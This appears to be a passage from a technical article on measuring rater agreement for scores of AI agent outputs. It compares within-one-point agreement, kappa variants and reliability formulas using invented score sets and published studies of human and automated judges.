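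*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists lower sensitivity to skewed data as an advantage of Gwet's coefficients, but warns against comparing their values with kappa. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own interpretive scale. A team that reports AC2 for scores like those in the second set should at least also report kappa and the agreement table, because a reader used to kappa would take an AC2 of 0.93 to mean that the raters can tell the outputs apart.

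## What does within-one-point agreement leave out?

Within-one-point agreement is 97% in both invented sets, although the raters tell outputs apart well in the first set and poorly in the second. The percentage is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the raters don't judge the work carefully, and on some scales even when they don't look at it at all.

### How often chance lands within a point

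On a scale with k scores, two raters who each score evenly and at random produce k × k equally likely pairs. In k of these pairs the scores match. In another 2 × (k − 1) the scores are neighbours, since there are k − 1 places where two scores meet and either rater can have the higher one. The probability of landing within one point is therefore

(k + 2 × (k − 1)) / k² = (3k − 2) / k²

| Scores on the scale | Exact agreement by chance | Within-one agreement by chance |
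|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 78% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 6 | 17% | 44% |
| 7 | 14% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% |

On a three-point scale, two raters differ by more than one point only when one gives the lowest score and the other the highest. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warned that short scales inflate within-one-point agreement. On a scale of 1 to 4, nearly all the scores are adjacent, so Stemler would find agreement below 90% surprising.

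On a scale with half-points, "adjacent agreement" could mean scores within a full point of each other or within half a point. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, it has nine possible scores, and two raters scoring at random land within a full point of each other 48% of the time but within half a point only 31% of the time. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, define the term as scores no more than n points apart, so a team has to state its n.

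Raters usually favour a few neighbouring scores, which makes it easier to land within a point of each other by chance. In the first set, given how often each rater used each score, chance would produce exact matches on 21.8% of outputs and one-point differences on 37.5%, for a total of 59%. In the second set, the only scores more than a point apart are 3 and 5, and chance would pair them on 0.14 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 7.1% of outputs, leaving 93% within one point. Shuffling rater 2's scores would therefore lower the observed within-one-point agreement by 38 percentage points in the first set and by only four in the second.

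Many writing tests traditionally reported only how often two readers agreed exactly or within one point. In *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, Powers (2000) used scores from about the first 1,500 people to take this American graduate admissions test to show how much of that agreement could arise by chance. Powers recommended routinely adding a statistic such as Cohen's kappa.

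### A rater who never looks

Suppose a third person gives every output in the second set a 4 without opening any of them. Rater 1 gave only 3s, 4s and 5s, so this person's within-one agreement with rater 1 is 100%, compared with 97% for rater 2, who read the work. Rater 1 gave 61% of the outputs a 4, so the third person's exact agreement is also higher, at 61% compared with 56% for rater 2. The third person's kappa with rater 1 is 0 with any of the usual weights, because the third person's scores don't vary.

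In the first set, rater 1 used the whole scale, and someone who gives every item the same score can reach at most 73% within-one-point agreement with rater 1, by always giving a 3. On a three-point scale, always giving the middle score produces 100% agreement, whatever scores the other rater gives.

Yannakoudakis and Cummins want any measure of automated essay scoring to penalise systems that always give the most common score. The same concern applies to human raters. If a team selects or pays its raters by within-one agreement, a rater who is unsure about an output does best to choose a score near the middle. In the first set, a score drawn at random from rater 2's has a 73% chance of being within a point of rater 1's score when rater 1 gave a 3, but only a 42% chance when rater 1 gave a 5 and 31% when rater 1 gave a 1. Within-one agreement is almost always lower at the ends of a scale than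 in the middle, Stemler notes, and the ends are where a team finds its best and worst outputs.

### Steady differences in severity

Within-one agreement doesn't show whether one rater consistently scores higher than the other. If one rater always scores exactly a point below the other, it is 100% even though the raters never give the same score. In the first set, the one-point differences run both ways, with rater 2 higher on 23 outputs and lower on 18. If rater 2 had scored higher on all 41, within-one agreement would still be 97%, but rater 2's average would exceed rater 1's by 0.39 points instead of 0.03. If the team then divided the remaining work, with rater 1 scoring one agent and rater 2 another, the second agent would gain about 0.4 points just from having the more generous rater.

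One-point differences can add up when a rubric has several criteria. Hill (2001) describes tests in Pennsylvania that scored each student's essay on five domains. If one rater scores every domain one point lower than the other, they agree within one point on each domain, but their totals differ by five. One rule Hill considers is to reread an essay when the two totals differ by at least three points. That rule would flag this essay, but a check for gaps of more than one point on any single domain would not.

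### Verdicts near a pass mark

If an output needs a 4 to pass, the raters in the first set disagree about whether 16 of the 100 outputs pass. On 14 of these, one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, which within-one-point agreement counts as agreement. The other two are among the three outputs in the set with scores more than a point apart. Both raters failed the third, with scores of 3 and 1.

The second set is worse. With the same pass mark, the raters disagree on 20 verdicts, and chance alone would produce about 24 disagreements. Of the 24 outputs that at least one rater failed, both failed only four. A team that relied on the 97% might let either rater decide alone which outputs to send back for repair, but the two would choose largely different ones.

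Some of these splits are unavoidable, because two careful raters will often give different scores to an output whose quality lies halfway between the descriptions of a 3 and a 4. Split verdicts are still worth counting separately, because one-point differences elsewhere on the scale don't affect whether an output passes.

### Eleven scores for each coding output

Published evaluations of agents show the same contrast between within-one agreement and kappa. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi and colleagues compared two people and an automated judge with a reference score set by a third person, using 56 outputs from coding agents, each scored from 0 to 2 on eleven dimensions. In the table, kappa is unweighted, the figures for people are averages of the two raters, and the last row weights the dimensions by their importance to users.

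| Dimension | People within one point of the reference | Judge within one point of the reference | People's kappa with the reference | Judge's kappa with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 100% | 100% | 0.148 | −0.057 |
| Robustness | 99.1% | 100% | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| Requirement implementation | 94.6% | 100% | 0.532 | 0.188 |
| Code execution | 93.8% | 94.6% | 0.762 | 0.287 |
| Feature richness | 70.5% | 91.1% | 0.123 | 0.135 |
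| **All eleven, weighted** | 95.2% | 97.5% | 0.542 | 0.173 |

For readability, both raters always scored within one point of the reference, but the kappa between them was 0.000, meaning they agreed no more than chance predicts. On a scale of 0 to 2, always scoring within one point means only that neither rater ever gave a 0 where the reference was 2, or a 2 where it was 0.

Overall, the judge did better than the people on within-one agreement and much worse on kappa. The judge was within a point of the reference more often than the people were on eight of the eleven dimensions, but the people had the higher kappa on ten.

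The robustness scores suggest how this can happen. The judge's kappa was exactly 0 with the reference and averaged 0 with the two people. The simplest explanation is that the judge gave all 56 outputs the same score. That score was almost certainly 1, because the judge's scores averaged slightly below the reference and were never more than a point away from it. A judge that always gives a 1 on this scale cannot miss by more than a point. The people did distinguish between outputs, but they missed by two points in one of their 112 comparisons, so their within-one agreement was lower.

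Averaging may also have raised the judge's within-one-point agreement. The judge scored each output three times, and the comparison used the average, rounded to a whole number. Two 2s and a 0 average 1.33, which rounds to 1, so a judge whose scores vary between 0 and 2 ends up with a 1, which is within one point of every possible grade. Each person's grade was a single score.

The people also had an advantage, because the third annotator had read their scores and reasons before setting the reference. The reference is therefore probably closer to their scores than an independent one would be, and the difference between 0.542 and 0.173 overstates how much better they were. Comparing the raters directly avoids this problem. The weighted average kappa was 0.341 between the two people and 0.144 between the judge and the people, a smaller but still clear gap. The judge had higher within-one agreement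 than the people even though the reference favoured them.

Shi and colleagues base their case for partly replacing human raters on a different measure: how often a rater agrees with the reference on whether an output is usable, meaning it scores above 0. The judge agreed 93.0% of the time and the human raters 92.9%. But a judge that gave every output a 1 would be right about every usable output, so the 93.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs the reference scored 0.

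### Half the sessions one level apart

Two raters can also score within one point of each other every time but give the same score only half the time. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using a coding agent for a data analysis task. Two of the researchers independently rated how much each person had delegated, on a five-level scale from an agent working alone to full human involvement. They rated sessions rather than output quality, but the statistics work the same way.

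The two researchers gave the same level to ten sessions and were one level apart on the other ten. Within-one agreement was 100% and quadratic kappa was 0.65. The mean squared difference was 0.50, nearly the same as in the invented sets. Kappa fell between the kappas of those two sets because the levels varied more than in the second set and less than in the first.

Ma and colleagues also divide people into two groups, calling those at level 3 or above "hands-on" and the rest "hands-off". If one researcher chose level 2 for a session and the other chose level 3, they disagreed about the person's group. Anywhere from none to all ten of the disagreements could be of this kind, and in a study of 20 people even three or four would matter. The researchers settled every difference by discussion before analysing the results, so for anyone they had placed in different groups, the final group depends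 on that discussion.

### Why essay tests use it

Within-one agreement comes from large-scale testing, where two readers score each essay and the organisers need a rule for when to pay for a third reading. According to Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, the standard practice is to add the two scores if they are identical or adjacent and to have a supervisor reread the essay if they are further apart. ACT, which runs an American college admissions test, still has two readers score each essay written on paper from 1 to 6 in four domains, and a third reader resolves any difference of more than one point. Within-one agreement on a domain is therefore the share of essays that need no third reading for that domain.

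Perelman defends accepting adjacent scores because quality varies continuously, but readers have to choose whole numbers. If an essay's true score is 3.4, a 3 and a 4 average 3.5, which is closer to the truth than two matching 3s. A one-point difference may therefore contain information that a match would lose. This defence works only if the team keeps both scores. If one person scores the remaining outputs alone, there is no second score to average, and an output like this essay gets a 3 or a 4 depending on who reads it.

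Testing organisations also set a minimum for exact agreement. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) lists ACT's standards for a six-point scale as at least 60% exact agreement and at least 95% agreement within one point. Two human raters easily met both standards when they scored 5,128 essays on the domain "ideas and analysis".

| | Two human raters | A rater who always gives a 4 |
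|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 68.0% | 39% |
| Within-one agreement | over 99% | 84% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.55 | 0 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.83 | 0 |

The right-hand column follows from the published distribution of the first rater's scores. The constant rater fails the first standard because 61% of the essays did not get a 4, and it fails the second because about 16% got a 1, 2 or 6. With scores distributed like these, chance alone gives within-one agreement of about 72%, well below 95%.

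On scores like those in the second set, the person who gives every output a 4 would meet both of these standards, with 61% and 100%, but Rater 2, who read the outputs, would fail the first, with 56%. ACT wrote its standards for a longer scale and more varied work, so a team that borrows them should first check how a rater who always gives the same score would do on the team's own data.

### When almost everyone scores above 98%

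Within-one agreement is also often too close to 100% to distinguish good raters from poor ones. Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 raters to one of two kinds of training and had them all score the same 50 essays. Over 99% of the scores were within a point of the experts' scores, so Raczynski counted only exact matches as accurate when comparing the two kinds of training.

MTEL, a set of licensing tests for teachers in Massachusetts, reports identical and adjacent scores together as "agreement". Candidates took one of these tests 487 times, including retakes, and two scorers rated the answers to two open questions.

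| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Within-one agreement | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Exact agreement | 77.2% | 75.2% |
| Inter-rater reliability | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The two questions differ considerably in reliability but barely in either kind of agreement. The small difference in within-one agreement may partly explain the gap in reliability, because large disagreements reduce reliability far more than small ones. But at 99.4% and 98.6%, the scorers were more than a point apart on only about three answers to the first question and seven to the second. That difference of four answers is too small to show that they had more trouble with the second question.

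### Counting the large disagreements

The outputs on which raters differ by more than a point are often more informative than the percentage. The first set has only three, so a team can read them all in an afternoon and find out what went wrong.

Kappa alone doesn't show what kind of disagreement the raters had. In *Trace2Eval*, the human raters' kappa with the reference was similar for readability (0.148) and feature richness (0.123). For readability, no score was more than a point from the reference. For feature richness, 33 of the 112 comparisons differed by more than a point, which on this scale means that one score was 0 and the other 2. The raters' feature richness scores also averaged 0.70 points below the reference, so the third annotator must usually have been more generous. The readability raters needed a clearer line between neighbouring scores, while the feature richness raters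 and the third annotator seem to have disagreed about what counts as a useful extra feature.

Within-one agreement of 70.5% on a three-point scale is far below what Stemler considers likely, and *TraceDance* is another exception, with 72.6% on a scale from 0 to 5. A low value is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a high value is much weaker evidence that there is none. Within-one agreement also treats all gaps of more than one point alike, so a 1 against a 5 counts the same as a 3 against a 5.

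The team can choose a different rule for third readings than the traditional one. Hill points out that tighter rules make scoring more accurate but require more rereading. In the first set, the team would reread three outputs if it checked only those with scores more than one point apart, and 44 if it checked every mismatch. If the scores will decide which outputs pass, the team could instead reread the 16 that one rater passed and the other failed. This would cover every disagreement that affects the decision, with about a third of the rereading needed to check every mismatch.

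### Correcting for chance

The formula for Cohen's kappa also works with within-one agreement in place of exact agreement:

chance-corrected within-one agreement = (observed within-one − chance within-one) / (1 − chance within-one)

For the first set this gives (0.970 − 0.593) / (1 − 0.593) = 0.93, and for the second (0.970 − 0.929) / (1 − 0.929) = 0.58. The result is a weighted kappa in which differences of up to one point have a weight of 0 and larger ones a weight of 1. SKLL produces the same values if the user turns on its option to treat scores one point apart as equal and asks for no weights.

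Correcting for chance separates the two sets, which both had 97% within-one-point agreement, but the second set's coefficient is unstable. Chance predicts 7.1 outputs with a two-point gap in that set, and the raters had three. If each rater had still given each score the same number of times, two such outputs would have raised the coefficient to 0.72 and four would have lowered it to 0.44. If rater 2's scores were shuffled, about 4% of the shuffles would produce three or fewer such outputs. In the first set, where chance predicts 41 large gaps, one more large gap would lower the coefficient only from 0.93 to 0.90.

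Correcting within-one-point agreement for chance does not make it count one-point differences. If one rater always scores a point below the other and their scores cover most of the scale, the corrected value is a perfect 1. It also doesn't show when a one-point difference puts the two raters on opposite sides of the pass mark. For the person who gives every output in the second set a 4, the corrected value is undefined, because observed and chance within-one agreement are both 100%.

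## What does a kappa of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 mean in practice?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The best-known labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977): poor below 0, slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that.

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted the records of patients from both cities into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none.

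### The same scores with different labels

The cut-offs for the labels are the same however kappa weights disagreements, so changing the weights can change the label. Unweighted kappa between the neurologists was 0.21 for the Winnipeg patients and 0.30 for the New Orleans patients, both "fair". Landis and Koch then counted neighbouring classes as agreement, which gives the chance-corrected within-one agreement described earlier. The values rose to 0.60 and 0.79, which they called "moderate" to "substantial". Quadratic weights also raise kappa for these diagnoses, to 0.52 and 0.63. All these values come from the same ratings, in which the neurologists chose the same class for only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.

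The label for the first set of invented scores depends even more on the weights. The table adds two other scales. One is the statistician Douglas Altman's revision of the Landis and Koch labels. The other is Domenic Cicchetti's, which *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) applied to psychiatrists' ratings of AI-written replies.

| Kappa for the first set | Landis and Koch | Altman | Cicchetti |
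|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, 0.44 | Moderate | Moderate | Fair |
| Linear, 0.66 | Substantial | Good | Good |
| Quadratic, 0.83 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

"Almost perfect" is an odd label for two raters who gave different scores to 44 of 100 outputs. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland prefers Altman's labels partly because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. Bland also points out that how much agreement is enough depends on how people will use the assessments, which no general set of labels can reflect.

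### Minimum values

The usual minimum for automated essay scoring is a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70 between a program's scores and a person's. It comes from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The reasoning, according to *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), is that the program then accounts for roughly half of the variance in scores, and error for the rest. The half comes from squaring 0.70, as one would a correlation, to get 0.49.

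Kappa can also be read as reliability. A kappa of 0.70 between two equally accurate raters then means that 70% of the variance in each rater's scores reflects real differences in the work. One rater's scores predict only 49% of the variance in the other's because both sets of scores contain errors.

Williamson and colleagues added two other checks to the minimum. Kappa between the program and a person should be less than 0.10 below kappa between two people. The program's average score should also be less than 0.15 standard deviations from the people's average.

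The check on averages can reveal a problem that kappa doesn't reflect. In the earlier variation on the first set where rater 2 scores higher in all 41 one-point disagreements, quadratic kappa is still 0.83, but the raters' averages differ by 0.39 points. That is 0.32 standard deviations, more than twice the limit.

A team should be cautious about applying the 0.70 minimum to agent outputs. Casabianca and colleagues studied a writing item worth 2 of the 43 points on an English test, so a wrong score on it could change only a small part of a student's total. A team that scores an agent output once and acts on the result has no other items to offset an error.

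Klaus Krippendorff set stricter cut-offs than Landis and Koch for his alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters. He considers values of 0.80 or more good, values from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable, and lower values too low to draw conclusions from the data. Alpha with squared distances is nearly equal to quadratic kappa when two raters use the scale in the same way. By his standard, a kappa of 0.65 is inadequate, although Landis and Koch would call it substantial.

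### One rater's score and the average of two

Quadratic kappa approximates an intraclass correlation, so it can serve as the reliability of one rater's score. If T is the variance that comes from differences between outputs and E is the variance of a rater's errors, then

k = T / (T + E)

Averaging two raters' scores leaves T unchanged and halves E, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore

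T / (T + E/2) = 2k / (1 + k)

Averaging two raters' scores raises reliability from 0.83 to 0.90 in the first set and from 0.31 to 0.47 in the second. With m raters, the formula becomes mk / (1 + (m − 1)k). A team would need to average about 11 raters' scores in the second set to match the reliability of a single rater in the first.

These formulas assume that the raters' errors are random and independent. If both raters miss the same fault, as with the expense tracker's incomplete export, their shared error is counted as part of the output's true quality, and averaging their scores doesn't remove it.

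The assumption also fails when one rater is consistently harsher than the other. In the earlier example, rater 1 used the scores from 2 to 5 equally often and rater 2 always scored one point lower. Quadratic kappa was 0.71, so the formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for the average. But both raters ranked the outputs in the same order, and the averages keep that order. The formula understates how reliable the averages are for ranking because it counts the difference in severity as random error.

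### Kappas of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 compared

The table shows what three values of quadratic kappa mean in practice, assuming that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with few ties and that the raters are equally accurate and equally severe.

| Consequence | Kappa 0.4 | Kappa 0.6 | Kappa 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of two raters' average | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Pairs of outputs that both raters put in the same order | 63% | 70% | 80% |
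| Outputs in both raters' top ten, out of 100 | about 3 | about 4 | about 6 |
| Split verdicts, if each rater passes half the outputs | 37% | 30% | 20% |
| Outputs one rater must score to match the precision of an error-free average of 100 | 250 | 167 | 125 |

If the scores were unrelated, the raters would put half of the pairs in the same order, have one output in common in their top tens and disagree on half of the verdicts. Even with a kappa of 0.8, their top tens differ noticeably. The percentages are approximate because real scores on a five-point scale have many ties. For the first set, the same calculation predicts that the raters would disagree on about 19% of verdicts, and they disagreed on 16% with a pass mark of 4.

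### The typical error of one score

Kappa is a ratio, and a team deciding whether a 4 is really better than a 3 needs to know the size of the error in points. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, each rater's errors account for half of the mean squared difference, so

typical error of one score = √(mean squared difference / 2)

For both invented sets, a single rater's error is √(0.53 / 2) = 0.51 points, the error of about half a point mentioned earlier. The error for the average of two raters is 0.36 points.

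A difference in severity between the raters inflates this figure because it adds to the mean squared difference. If one rater always scores one point lower than the other, the formula gives 0.71 even though neither rater makes random errors. To estimate the random error alone, a team can subtract the square of the difference between the raters' average scores from the mean squared difference before applying the formula.

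### Ranking agents by average score

A modest kappa may be good enough for comparing agents, because random errors shrink when scores are averaged. But averaging does not reduce the advantage, described earlier, that an agent gets from having the more generous rater. The table assumes that scores vary as much as in the first set and that rater 2 scores 0.39 points higher on average, as in the altered version of that set.

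| Outputs scored per agent | Typical random error in the gap between the agents | Error from the severity difference |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The random error includes chance variation in which outputs the team sampled. With 2,500 outputs per agent, the team's estimate of the gap would be very precise but still wrong, because it would include the difference in severity between the raters. If each rater instead scores half of each agent's outputs, that difference affects both averages equally and cancels out.

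In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2026) found a clear difference between their AI agent and human audiologists, although the ratings were only moderately reliable. The agent and 17 practising audiologists held written consultations with a simulated patient in 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English. Two of four blinded raters, all audiologists, scored each consultation on a 21-item rubric. For the overall score, the intraclass correlation was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. The formula 2k / (1 + k) predicts the second figure from the first.

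In 115 pairs, the same rater scored both the AI's and the human's consultation on the same case, so a rater who was strict with everyone could not favour either side. The AI scored higher in 107 pairs, lower in five, and the same in three. Its average lead was 1.35 points on a five-point scale, more than twice one rater's typical error, which was about 0.6 points as estimated from the published figures. Averaging over 58 cases reduced the effect of that error.

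The intraclass correlation of 0.57 covers the AI's and the humans' consultations together. About three-fifths of the variance in the two-rater averages came from the gap between these two groups. The raters would probably have looked less reliable if they had scored only the AI's consultations, which were much more alike. So the study is good evidence that these raters preferred the AI's consultations to the humans', but weaker evidence that they could tell which of two AI consultations was better.

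The comparison between languages is less reliable. The AI led by 1.75 points in Chinese and 0.91 in English, but one of the four raters scored only Chinese cases and gave the AI by far the largest lead, 2.34 points. Without that rater, the AI's lead in Chinese falls to about 1.3 points. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of language from the effect of the raters.

Agreement between raters also can't show whether the rubric measured the right things. Li and colleagues had used the rubric's 21 items to develop the AI's instructions, so the AI had an advantage on whatever those items measured. They raise this concern and note that blind rating does not remove it.

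### Judging single outputs

Choosing the better of two outputs is harder than comparing averages, because errors in single scores don't average out. Suppose a rater gives one output a 4 and another a 3. If quality and rating errors both have bell-shaped distributions, the output with the 4 is actually better about 89% of the time in the first set and 78% in the second. If a team trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring output in such pairs, more than a fifth of the examples from the second set would teach it to prefer the worse output.

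High scores also tend to be partly luck. The best guess at an output's quality is therefore closer to the average than the score itself:

best guess = average score + kappa × (score − average score)

For an output that rater 1 scored 5, this gives about 4.7 in the first set and 4.4 in the second. Rater 2's actual averages for those outputs, 4.60 and 4.44, are close to these guesses. A team that looks only at rater 1's 5s in the second set will therefore overestimate how much better those outputs are than the rest.

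If a wrong choice would have serious consequences, a second rater may be worth paying for even when kappa is around 0.8. At a kappa of 0.4, two raters are not enough for most decisions about single outputs, because the average of their scores has a reliability of only 0.57.

### Applying a pass mark

When scores only decide whether an output passes, the relevant figures are the number of outputs that one rater passes and the other fails, and the pass-or-fail kappa. In the first set, that kappa is 0.67 at a pass mark of 4.

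Averaging the two scores doesn't settle every split verdict. In the first set, 14 outputs average exactly 3.5. The team would pass 48 outputs if it rounds these averages up, but only 34 if it requires an average of at least 4. The team should choose a rule before scoring, or send these outputs to a third rater.

Differences in rater severity matter here even if the same raters score every agent. In the altered version of the first set, rater 2 would pass about 40% more outputs than rater 1. Scoring more outputs would measure this difference more precisely but would not reduce it.

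### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models wrote to invented messages about mental health. They trained together for 90 minutes and then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

Agreement was low on all eight. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.30 for active listening. When all the ratings were pooled, the correlation was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the average of three, as the formula for three raters predicts.

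The boundaries ratings show why averaging may not help. Rater C, a psychiatrist, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Rater A gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Of the 170 replies that Rater A scored 4, Rater C scored 163 (96%) as 2. Rater C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies, so C was applying a standard that almost no reply met, rather than marking down the ones A liked.

C explained in an interview afterwards that they gave a reply a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The psychiatrists' general priorities also differed. A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and C stressed the user's culture and circumstances.

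Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical principles, and that more training or discussion would not resolve it. The interviews support this for boundaries, where C's explanation fits the scores very closely. But the rubric probably contributed to the disagreement. It described a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommended a doctor but never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description fully. Asking about the disclaimer and overstepping separately might have produced much better agreement, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters.

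Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, which in this rubric means a partial disclaimer and slightly over-directive advice. Neither psychiatrist described the reply that way. More raters would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many thought like A and how many like C.

Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their principles before they start rating, keeping their ratings separate where those principles conflict, and sending the most disputed replies for further human review. Experts disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, so the average rating was least informative in some of the cases where a mistake could do the most harm.

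### Telling noise, severity and standards apart

The agreement table gives some clues about the cause of a low kappa, and having the raters score some outputs again gives others.

| Cause | In the agreement table | When the raters score again | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Disagreements fall about equally on both sides of the diagonal | Many disagreements move to other outputs | Clearer descriptions, or more raters per output |
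| Severity difference | Most disagreements fall on one side, and the raters' totals differ | The gap between their averages remains | Each rater scores some of every agent's outputs |
| Different standards | Disagreements may cluster in a few cells, or one rater's scores may hardly vary | The raters disagree about the same outputs | Choose a standard, or score the disputed qualities separately |

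In the first set, rater 2 was higher on 24 outputs and lower on 20, which is what random error would produce. The two neurologists, by contrast, disagreed about 85 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, and in 70 of those cases the Winnipeg neurologist was more confident that the patient had multiple sclerosis. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 cases certain, and the New Orleans neurologist called 44 certain.

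The share of the squared disagreement that comes from severity is the squared difference between the raters' averages divided by the mean squared difference between their ratings. For the Winnipeg patients, the averages differ by 0.51 classes, so the share is 0.51² / 1.13, or about 23%. Adjusting for severity would raise quadratic kappa only from 0.52 to 0.59. Of the 85 disagreements, 33 were cases that the Winnipeg neurologist called certain and the other neurologist called probable, so the two may have needed different amounts of evidence to call a case certain.

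Different standards can also produce the same table of scores as random error. In the first set, rater 1 gave a 3 and rater 2 a 4 to eight outputs, and six outputs got the reverse. If the eight were all short reports without sources and the six were all long reports with many sources, the table would be the same, but the raters would disagree about the value of brevity and would do so again on the next batch.

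To find out why two raters disagree, a team can read their reasons and check whether the disputed outputs have something in common. It can also repeat a few outputs later in the queue, as Granqvist and colleagues did with five questions. If each rater gives the same scores as before and the two still disagree, random error is an unlikely cause, unless they remembered their earlier scores. Jafari and colleagues had each psychiatrist rate each reply only once, so they could not measure how much of the disagreement came from raters being inconsistent with themselves.

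## Is agreement between two people a ceiling for an automated judge?

Evaluations of agents often produce more outputs than people can score. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 23 agent configurations on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. This produced about 7,600 parts of deliverables to score from 1 to 5. An automated judge scored them, and two people scored 72 parts as a check.

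Teams often use a small double-scored set like this to decide whether to trust their judge. Two people and the judge score the same outputs, and the people don't see the judge's scores. The team then compares the agreement between the two people with the agreement between the judge and each person. If the figures are close, the team has the judge score everything else. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reported a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people and 0.76 between people, and concluded that the judge was about as consistent with people as they were with each other.

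An automated judge can agree with a person more closely than two people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, and showed that it is especially likely when the people's ratings are noisy. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a result of theirs in which models scored 67% and people 57% on F1, a measure of classification accuracy. Some researchers still treat agreement between people as an upper limit. For example, *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), a study of recommending skills to AI agents, calls it a "human ceiling".

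### Two people's errors or one

The difference between two people's scores includes both people's errors. A judge that made no errors would differ from one person only by that person's errors. In the first set, the mean squared difference between the raters is 0.53, but between an errorless judge and one rater it would be about half that, 0.27.

Let T again be the variance from differences between outputs and E that of a rater's errors. For two equally accurate people who err independently, the correlation between their scores is their reliability, r = T / (T + E). The errorless judge's scores have a variance of T, so

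correlation of an errorless judge with one person = T / √(T × (T + E)) = √r

The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number itself, so the real limit is higher than the agreement between people.

| | Two people | Errorless judge and one person, correlation | Errorless judge and one person, quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| *PsychAgent* | 0.675 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
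| Second set | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Kappa is slightly lower than the correlation because a person's errors make their scores vary more than the errorless judge's. If the judge's scores were stretched to the same spread, kappa would equal the correlation.

Treating agreement between two people as a ceiling does little harm when they agree almost perfectly. On one of the two tasks in *SkillSelect-Serve*, kappa between people was 0.965, and its square root is only slightly higher, at 0.98. The supposed ceiling is most misleading when people agree poorly, and it is then also easy to reach. A judge that makes as many random errors as one person will match the agreement between people exactly. For outputs like those in the second set, a judge could match it with a kappa of 0.31, although about 69% of the variance in its scores would be error.

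### A judge that agreed with people better than they agreed with each other

The judge in *PsychAgent* exceeded the supposed ceiling on every dimension. An automated judge, Gemini-3, and two graduate students with psychology-related training scored 522 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. The dialogues came from three AI counsellors: PsychAgent, TheraMind and Qwen3-Max. The first three columns of figures are the published quadratic kappas, and the last two are calculated from them.

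| Dimension | Persons A and B | Judge and A | Judge and B | Limit if A and B are equally reliable | Judge's implied reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 0.606 | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Interaction | 0.576 | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Intervention | 0.747 | 0.812 | 0.907 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Perception | 0.546 | 0.660 | 0.843 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| **All ratings** | 0.675 | 0.770 | 0.877 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

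To estimate the judge's reliability, we can treat the three kappas as correlations and assume that the only thing the three sets of scores share is the quality of the dialogue. Each correlation is then the product of two numbers, one per rater, for how closely that rater's scores follow quality. Multiplying the judge's two correlations and dividing by the people's cancels the numbers for A and B and leaves the judge's number squared, which is its reliability:

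0.770 × 0.877 / 0.675 = 1.00

The same method gives a reliability of 0.59 for A and 0.77 for B. These values are approximate because quadratic kappa can differ from a correlation and the kappas have sampling error.

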